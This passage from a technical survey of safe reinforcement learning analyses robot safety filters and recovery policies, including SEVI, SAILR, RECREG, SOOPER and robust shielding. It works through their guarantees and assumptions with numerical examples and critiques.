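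The variance for an action can also be low when the recordings cover the action but not what follows it. SEVI's target uses the next state's predicted risk but not its variance. Suppose a robot on a ramp cannot stop once it has passed the halfway mark, and the recordings end just beyond that mark. Many recordings show the robot crossing the mark, so the critic has strong evidence for that action. But the target is 0.99 times the network's output for the unexplored half. If that output is low, the filter accepts the action, and the variance becomes high only when the robot can no longer stop.

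Seo and colleagues' method handles this case better. It counts entering the unexplored lower half as a failure and propagates the warning to states higher up the ramp, where the robot can still brake. It needs an accurate model of only the upper half, which the recordings cover.

### Caution that prevents learning

Uncertainty falls when new data arrives, but a rejected action produces no data. The braking robot's recordings stop at speed 5, so a good uncertainty measure would reject speed 6 everywhere. This would prevent the fatal extrapolation described earlier, but it would also rule out speed 6 with 100 free cells ahead, where stopping takes only 21. SEVI trains its critic before online learning begins, so the task policy's later experience would not lift this limit.

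The same effect appeared in the car experiment by Nakamura and colleagues. When they removed all right turns from the recordings, the filter classified as unsafe every state from which only a right turn would have avoided the obstacle, because the world model had not learned that the car could turn right.

The extra caution did not visibly hurt performance in SEVI's three tasks, where the final policies succeeded more often than those trained with the plain critic. The task policy had 50 successful demonstrations to learn from, so it probably didn't need to go far beyond the data. The restriction would hinder a robot more if it had to discover a new way of doing a task.

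A separate uncertainty estimate shows where more data would help. An action with low predicted risk but high variance, such as driving at speed 6 on a long empty track, is a good candidate for a supervised trial. A conservative critic gives high risk estimates to both known hazards and untried actions, so an engineer cannot tell from its output which need testing. Seo and colleagues suggest also rewarding the robot for visiting uncertain states, though it would need some other protection during those visits.

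### A recovery policy outside its own data

Handing over control in an unfamiliar state helps only if the recovery policy works there. SEVI's recovery policy learned only from demonstrations near known failures. A new object on the table raises the critic's uncertainty, but the recovery policy was not trained on that object either. The policy's training reward also came from the critic's risk estimates, and no test checks its actions before the robot carries them out.

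This is less serious close to the data because SEVI's recovery policy has a narrow job, and backing away from a socket is often the right response to several different problems. Shithil and Liu tested two kinds of recovery in the USB task, moving away after an unintended contact and freeing a stuck connector. Using both signals instead of risk alone reduced unsafe events from 32 to 16 in the first case and from 33 to 15 in the second. But people had demonstrated recoveries in this task, so the result doesn't show how the policy behaves in a situation that nobody demonstrated.

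The recovery policy in the latent filters learns to return the robot to familiar states, which it can do while the robot is still near them. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unexpected disturbance occurs. If someone puts a vase in front of the arm during a run, every available action may count as uncertain. The policy then picks the action that its model rates least uncertain, even though the model's training data included no vases.

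## Guarantees proved for learned critics, and their assumptions

A measure of uncertainty can trigger a handover to the recovery policy, but it does not limit how often the robot has an accident. Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved such a limit for their conservative critic, though it was too loose to be useful at their published settings. Other researchers have proved stronger theorems by changing what the critic estimates or how the filter uses it. Each theorem relies on an assumption in place of a model of the environment.

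### Comparing an action with the recovery policy

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, do not compare an action's risk with a fixed threshold. Their method, SAILR, overrides the task policy when its proposal is clearly riskier than what the recovery policy would do in the same state:

Q_risk(s, a) − Q_risk(s, a_rec) > η

Here a_rec is the recovery policy's action and η is a small tolerance. Both values are defined with the recovery policy acting from the next step on.

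This rule works at both low and high discounts. With γ_risk = 0.8, the braking robot's fatal acceleration at 54 cells has the value 0.107, so a threshold of 0.3 would accept it. Braking has the value 0, so the rule rejects the acceleration for any η below 0.107. With γ_risk = 0.99, a steady 1% risk from wind gives every action the value 0.497, and a threshold of 0.3 would reject them all. SAILR accepts the harmless ones because actions exposed to the same wind have the same value. It also leaves the task policy in control where the recovery policy can't help, such as at speed 3 with one free cell, where every action ends in a crash on the next move.

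The critic does not have to be exact, but its estimates must be consistent from one step to the next. Wagener and colleagues call a filter σ-admissible if, for every safe state and every action,

Q_risk(s, a) + σ ≥ γ_risk · E[ Q_risk(s′, a′_rec) ]

where a′_rec is the recovery action in the next state and a violating next state counts as 1. Suppose the critic rates an action at 0.02 and the state it always leads to at 0.10. With γ_risk = 0.99, σ must then be at least 0.079. A critic that overestimates every risk by the same amount meets the condition with σ = 0. One that overestimates risk in only a few states may not, because the estimate jumps when the robot enters them.

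For any task policy, the theorem then limits the risk of the composite policy:

chance of a violation ≤ Q_risk(start, a_rec) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ_risk)

The first term is the critic's estimate of the recovery policy's own risk from the start. Each step can add at most η, the extra risk the filter allows, and at most σ, from inconsistencies in the critic. The factor 1/(1 − γ_risk) is the average length of a run that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ_risk. The theorem limits the chance of a violation in such a run, so late violations still count for less.

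The critic must be very accurate for the limit to be useful. With γ_risk = 0.99, the last term is 100 · (σ + η). If a critic's estimates differ from those of an admissible critic by at most e everywhere, the error can raise the limit by as much as 199e. To keep this increase below 0.04, e must be about 0.0002 or less. An error slightly above 0.005 in one state is enough to push the limit above 1, where it is meaningless.

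SAILR trains the task policy in a surrogate environment, identical to the real one except that a rejected action ends the episode with a reward of −1. The real robot continues under the recovery policy, but the training data stops when that policy takes over. The least risky action in a state always passes SAILR's test, so the best policy in the surrogate environment never triggers the filter. A filter with a fixed threshold can reject every action in a state, and the best policy may then collect rewards on the way to that state and accept the penalty.

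As a result, SAILR's guarantee can still hold when the filter is switched off after training. The limit on the learned policy's risk grows by however much its return in the surrogate environment falls short of the best possible. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the best return can be as high as 100, so a policy that reaches 99% of it may fall short by 1, which makes the limit meaningless.

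Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot and a simulated runner. On the runner, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than methods that optimise reward under a cost limit. A version that used a hand-written rule about the height of a body part had no violations during training, but its policy was consistently unsafe once the filter was off, probably because the rule sometimes rejected every action. These experiments used a cost that rises near the unsafe region, and some versions simulated the recovery policy in a dynamics model, so they provide little evidence about critics that learn only from accident labels.

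### Undiscounted risk and a budget for every step

RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, is the direct formal successor of Recovery RL. It keeps the two policies but changes the test for switching between them. Its critic estimates the probability of ever violating the specification if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the recovery policy. The critic also receives the state of the specification's automaton as input.

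To train the recovery policy on this probability, RECREG gives a penalty of 1 for every step after a violation and discounts only those steps. With a discount of 0.99, the penalties in every run with a violation add up to 100, no matter when the violation happens. Minimising the average total penalty therefore minimises the probability of a violation. Because steps before a violation are not discounted, training would never correct a wrong estimate for a parked robot. The convergence proof avoids this problem by starting every entry in the table at 0, which is the correct value for a robot that can stay safe.

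The filter compares the risk at each step t with a threshold ε_t, and the thresholds must sum to at most ε, the limit for the whole run. For 100 steps and a limit of 5%, an equal split gives 0.05% per step. For runs without a fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), which, with the same 5% limit, allows a risk of 3% in the first step but only 0.03% in the tenth. An equal split is usually too cautious, so in practice they also keep a running budget and subtract from it only the chance of an immediate violation at each step.

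Theorem 1 in their paper assumes that the recovery policy's risk from the starting state is below ε and that the thresholds add up to at most ε. The composite policy's risk is then supposed to be at most ε, whatever the task policy proposes. The proof considers the last step t at which the filter accepted a task action. If there was no such step, the recovery policy acted throughout, and its risk is below ε. Otherwise, the risk from step t on is below ε_t, and the proof bounds the earlier risk by the sum of the earlier thresholds.

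That last step of the argument is incomplete, because the recovery policy may also have acted before step t and taken risks that no threshold covers. Suppose ε is 5% and a run has ten steps, each with a threshold of 0.5%. In the first step, every action has a risk of just under 5%. After that, the recovery policy is safe, but the task policy always proposes an action with a risk of just under 0.5%. The filter rejects the first proposal and accepts the other nine, so the total risk is about 1 − 0.95 · 0.995⁹, or 9.2%.

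The corrected limit, which can be almost 2ε, is the recovery policy's starting risk plus the sum of the thresholds. A designer can still keep the total at 5%, for example by allowing 2.5% for each part. If the recovery policy's starting risk is zero, the theorem holds as stated.

When training the task policy, RECREG gives rejected proposals the value 0, the lowest possible when rewards are never negative. Goodall and Belardinelli prefer this to the relabelling in Recovery RL because a filter that is still inaccurate early in training may let some unsafe actions through, and the task policy can then get stuck proposing them for their high rewards.

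### Three ways to calculate the risk

RECREG can run the same test with three levels of knowledge:

- In the exact mode, the designer knows the transition probabilities, so the program can calculate each action's risk. The guarantee, with the correction above, holds from the first training step.
- In the model-based mode, the program estimates the probabilities by counting how often each action led to each next state. It then calculates the risk over a limited number of steps and subtracts a safety margin from the threshold.
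- In the model-free mode, the program learns the risk directly through a chain of tables. One table holds the chance of a violation within one step, the next within two steps, and so on.

The two learned modes estimate risk only over the next H steps, so they need the assumption that if an action's total risk exceeds the threshold, its risk over those H steps does too. For the braking robot at speed 10, ten steps are enough. But if the recovery policy has a constant risk of 0.01% per step, the total takes about 100 steps to reach 1%.

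The table lists the average reward followed by the share of runs without a violation on four small test problems. It includes ProbShield, an earlier method that also needs known probabilities.

| Task (required safety) | RECREG exact | RECREG model-based | RECREG model-free | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming (0.96) | −21.4 / 0.951 | −22.9 / 0.985 | −21.7 / 0.961 | −26.0 / 0.990 |
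| Bridge crossing (0.95) | 1.00 / 1.000 | 1.00 / 0.998 | 1.00 / 0.998 | 0.93 / 0.978 |
| Colour bomb, third rule (0.99) | 26.3 / 0.997 | 23.2 / 0.996 | 26.5 / 0.979 | 19.0 / 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman (0.99) | 1.00 / 0.997 | 0.06 / 0.984 | 0.91 / 0.894 | 0.97 / 0.993 |

In Mini Pacman, the exact mode scored well and was almost always safe. The model-free mode had a violation in 10.6% of runs, above the 1% limit. The model-based mode came close to the limit but earned almost no reward. All three use the same filter design, so most of the difference comes from learning the risk.

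Goodall and Belardinelli write that RECREG matched the safety requirement in almost all cases. In their tables, each learned mode reached the required average in only five of the nine tasks, though most of the shortfalls were one or two percentage points. They call Recovery RL the closest competitor, but their results tables contain no figures for it.

ProbShield earned less reward than the exact mode in all four tasks. ProbShield lets the agent divide its risk budget among the possible next states, which restricts the agent less in theory but gives it a much larger set of choices that is harder to learn.

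### How many visits the model-based guarantee needs

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the model-based filter works with high probability once the robot has tried every action in every state often enough. The sufficient number of visits per state-action pair is on the order of

(H / ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A| · |S| / δ)

Here ε′ is the tolerated error in a risk estimate, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance that the estimates are wrong. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01, 1,000 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the first factor is a million and the logarithm is 11.3. The result is about 1.1 · 10¹⁰ visits for each of the 4,000 pairs.

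This formula omits constant factors. With the constants from the lemma behind it, the same numbers give 1.4 · 10⁹ visits. At ten moves per second, collecting that many for every pair would take almost 18,000 years.

The state-action pairs include dangerous ones, so an action that always causes a crash would have to cause 1.4 billion crashes before the theorem applies. The filter is meant to block such actions, so the better it works, the longer the robot takes to reach the required count.

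The formula allows any action to lead to any of the 1,000 states. If the designer knows which ten states each action can lead to, the same calculation gives a lower figure, about 36 million visits.

A tolerance ε′ of 0.01 is also too coarse for all but the shortest runs. It must be smaller than every step's threshold, so over 100 steps the thresholds would add up to more than 1. For a total limit of 5% over 100 steps, ε′ must be below 0.0005, which multiplies the required visits by 400.

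The theorem's confidence also falls by 2δ at every step, so with δ = 0.05 it reaches zero after ten steps. This is easier to fix because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing δ to 0.000025 leaves 95% confidence over 1,000 steps and raises the number of visits by about 1%.

The theorem guarantees nothing until the robot reaches the required count. The estimates are plain frequencies, so an action that the robot has tried twice without an accident gets an estimated risk of 0. An action it has never tried has no frequency, so the program needs a default, and if that default treats untried actions as harmless, the filter allows them.

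The count is sufficient but not necessary, and the small test problems surely needed far fewer visits to reach 97 to 99.8% safety. The model-free mode has no such count, and its convergence proof requires the robot to visit every pair infinitely often, including the pairs that the filter blocks.

### What remains with a neural network

For image inputs, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains policies inside a learned world model. Before each action, the program simulates 512 continuations that start with the proposed action and then follow the recovery policy for 30 or 50 steps. If more than 1% of them end in a predicted violation, the recovery policy takes over.

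They state that their results carry over if the world model is accurate enough, which in the small problems means that its predicted probabilities are within ε′/H of the true ones for every state and action. With camera images, the robot may never see the same picture twice, so nobody can check this accuracy by counting visits.

Other parts of the proof don't apply either. A threshold of 1% at every step adds up to 270 over the longest Seaquest episodes, which last 27,000 steps, while a probability can't exceed 1. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that choosing the step threshold freely gives up the guarantee. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a 1% chance of error, their formula requires about 106,000 simulated continuations per decision instead of 512.

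The Seaquest experiments tested two requirements separately. Each table entry gives the average reward, followed by the violation rate in units of 1 in 10,000.

| Method | Surface only with a diver, keep enough oxygen, avoid hits | Surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without safety | 2,440 / 5.3 | 2,440 / 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with an adaptive penalty | 706 / 9.8 | 580 / 1.9 |
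| AMBS, the researchers' earlier filter | 2,350 / 4.2 | 2,480 / 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 / 4.4 | 2,700 / 2.5 |

RECREG earned the highest reward under both requirements, but AMBS had slightly fewer violations. For the first requirement, DreamerV3 came close even without safety measures, because the rules largely describe good play.

In three simulated driving tasks, RECREG reduced the violation rate by a factor of 9 to 23 compared with plain DreamerV3, but lost more than half of the reward in two of them. Goodall and Belardinelli call its results there almost indistinguishable from those of AMBS.

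### Starting from a trusted policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the missing model mainly with a recovery policy that people already trust. This policy can come from a simulator or recorded data, and it may perform poorly as long as it is cautious. The theory assumes that it stays within the safety budget in every environment consistent with the prior knowledge, and that in every state it is at least as safe as the best policy that respects the budget.

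SOOPER also learns a model of the robot's motion, with an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. The proof assumes that the true motion always lies within the model's error bounds, that the noise is normally distributed, and that the motion is smooth, with known limits on how quickly it can change.

At each step, the filter adds the cost so far to the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the recovery policy. The prediction includes a penalty for uncertainty. If the sum reaches the budget d, the recovery policy acts.

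The theoretical penalty is large. Its weight is about 3,400 for costs of at most 1, six state variables, noise of 0.1, a discount of 0.99 and a confidence factor of 1. At that weight, an uncertainty of 0.0001 in a single predicted step would add 0.34 to the predicted cost.

According to the theorem, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode, with high probability. However, the filter's rule seems to allow a higher expected cost when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 0.05, a violation costs 1, and the recovery policy is perfectly safe. The task policy keeps proposing an action with a 5% chance of a violation. With a discount of 0.99, the predicted cost is 0.0495, so the filter accepts the action. If no violation occurs, the cost so far is still 0, and the filter accepts the same action again.

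After ten such steps, the chance of a violation is 40% and the expected discounted cost is about 0.38. Heck and colleagues' three-step example exceeded its limit for the same reason, since a risk that did not lead to an accident is not recorded. The rule works better where costs build up predictably, because the cost so far then reflects most of the risk the robot has taken.

SOOPER also trains the task policy in simulated episodes that end when the filter would intervene. SAILR gives a fixed reward of −1 at that point, whereas SOOPER gives a cautious estimate of the reward the recovery policy would still earn. The task policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover only when it can earn more by staying in control.

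Wendl and colleagues found that SOOPER always stayed within its budget in five simulated tasks where the recovery policy came from an environment with different dynamics. They then trained a remote-controlled race car, making 60 decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car stayed within the budget throughout all five runs, and its final reward was about twice that of the initial policy. The budget limits an average cost, and they list limits on the probability of entering particular states as future work.

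### Starting from samples of the environment

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses transitions recorded in earlier runs or a simulator instead of known transition probabilities. For each action in each state, an algorithm calculates a set of probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence. The shield is then built for the worst probabilities in each set. The designer still has to supply a finite safety abstraction, but it doesn't need exact probabilities.

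This shield divides up a risk budget as ProbShield does. With each action, the agent proposes a budget for every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the worst-case average of these budgets is at most the current budget. A violating state must have a budget of 1, and every other state must have a budget at least as large as its unavoidable risk.

Heck and colleagues' three-step example limits the total risk to 20%. The last step has an unavoidable 10% risk, and each of the first two has an optional 10% risk. If the agent takes the optional risk in the first step, the risk v over the remaining steps must satisfy 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · v ≤ 0.2, so v can be at most 0.111. Taking the second optional risk would leave only 0.012 for the last step, which needs 0.1, so the shield blocks it and the total risk is 19%.

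The budgets also explain why this result doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' proof that no shield can both enforce a risk limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their corridor example, the correct decision depended on what the robot would have done in the corridor it didn't enter. With budgets, the agent has to commit beforehand, for example by assigning 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right. The paper proves that under mild assumptions its shield accepts every policy that is safe for the estimated sets of probabilities, and no others.

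With few samples, the sets are wide and the shield is strict. In the three-step example, one optional risk fits within the 20% limit only if the worst-case risk of each risky step is at most 10.56%. If the measured frequency is 10%, a 95% confidence interval based on Hoeffding's inequality needs about 59,000 samples per action to bring the worst case that low. With fewer, the shield blocks the optional action, and with fewer than about 185, the worst-case unavoidable risk exceeds 20%, so no valid shield exists.

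Unlike the model-based mode of RECREG, this method does not require the robot to try dangerous actions, because the shield blocks any action whose worst case is too risky. Missing data therefore reduces reward rather than safety. However, the samples must come from the environment where the robot will operate. If the floor ices over after the recordings, the sets may no longer contain the true probabilities, and the guarantee no longer applies.
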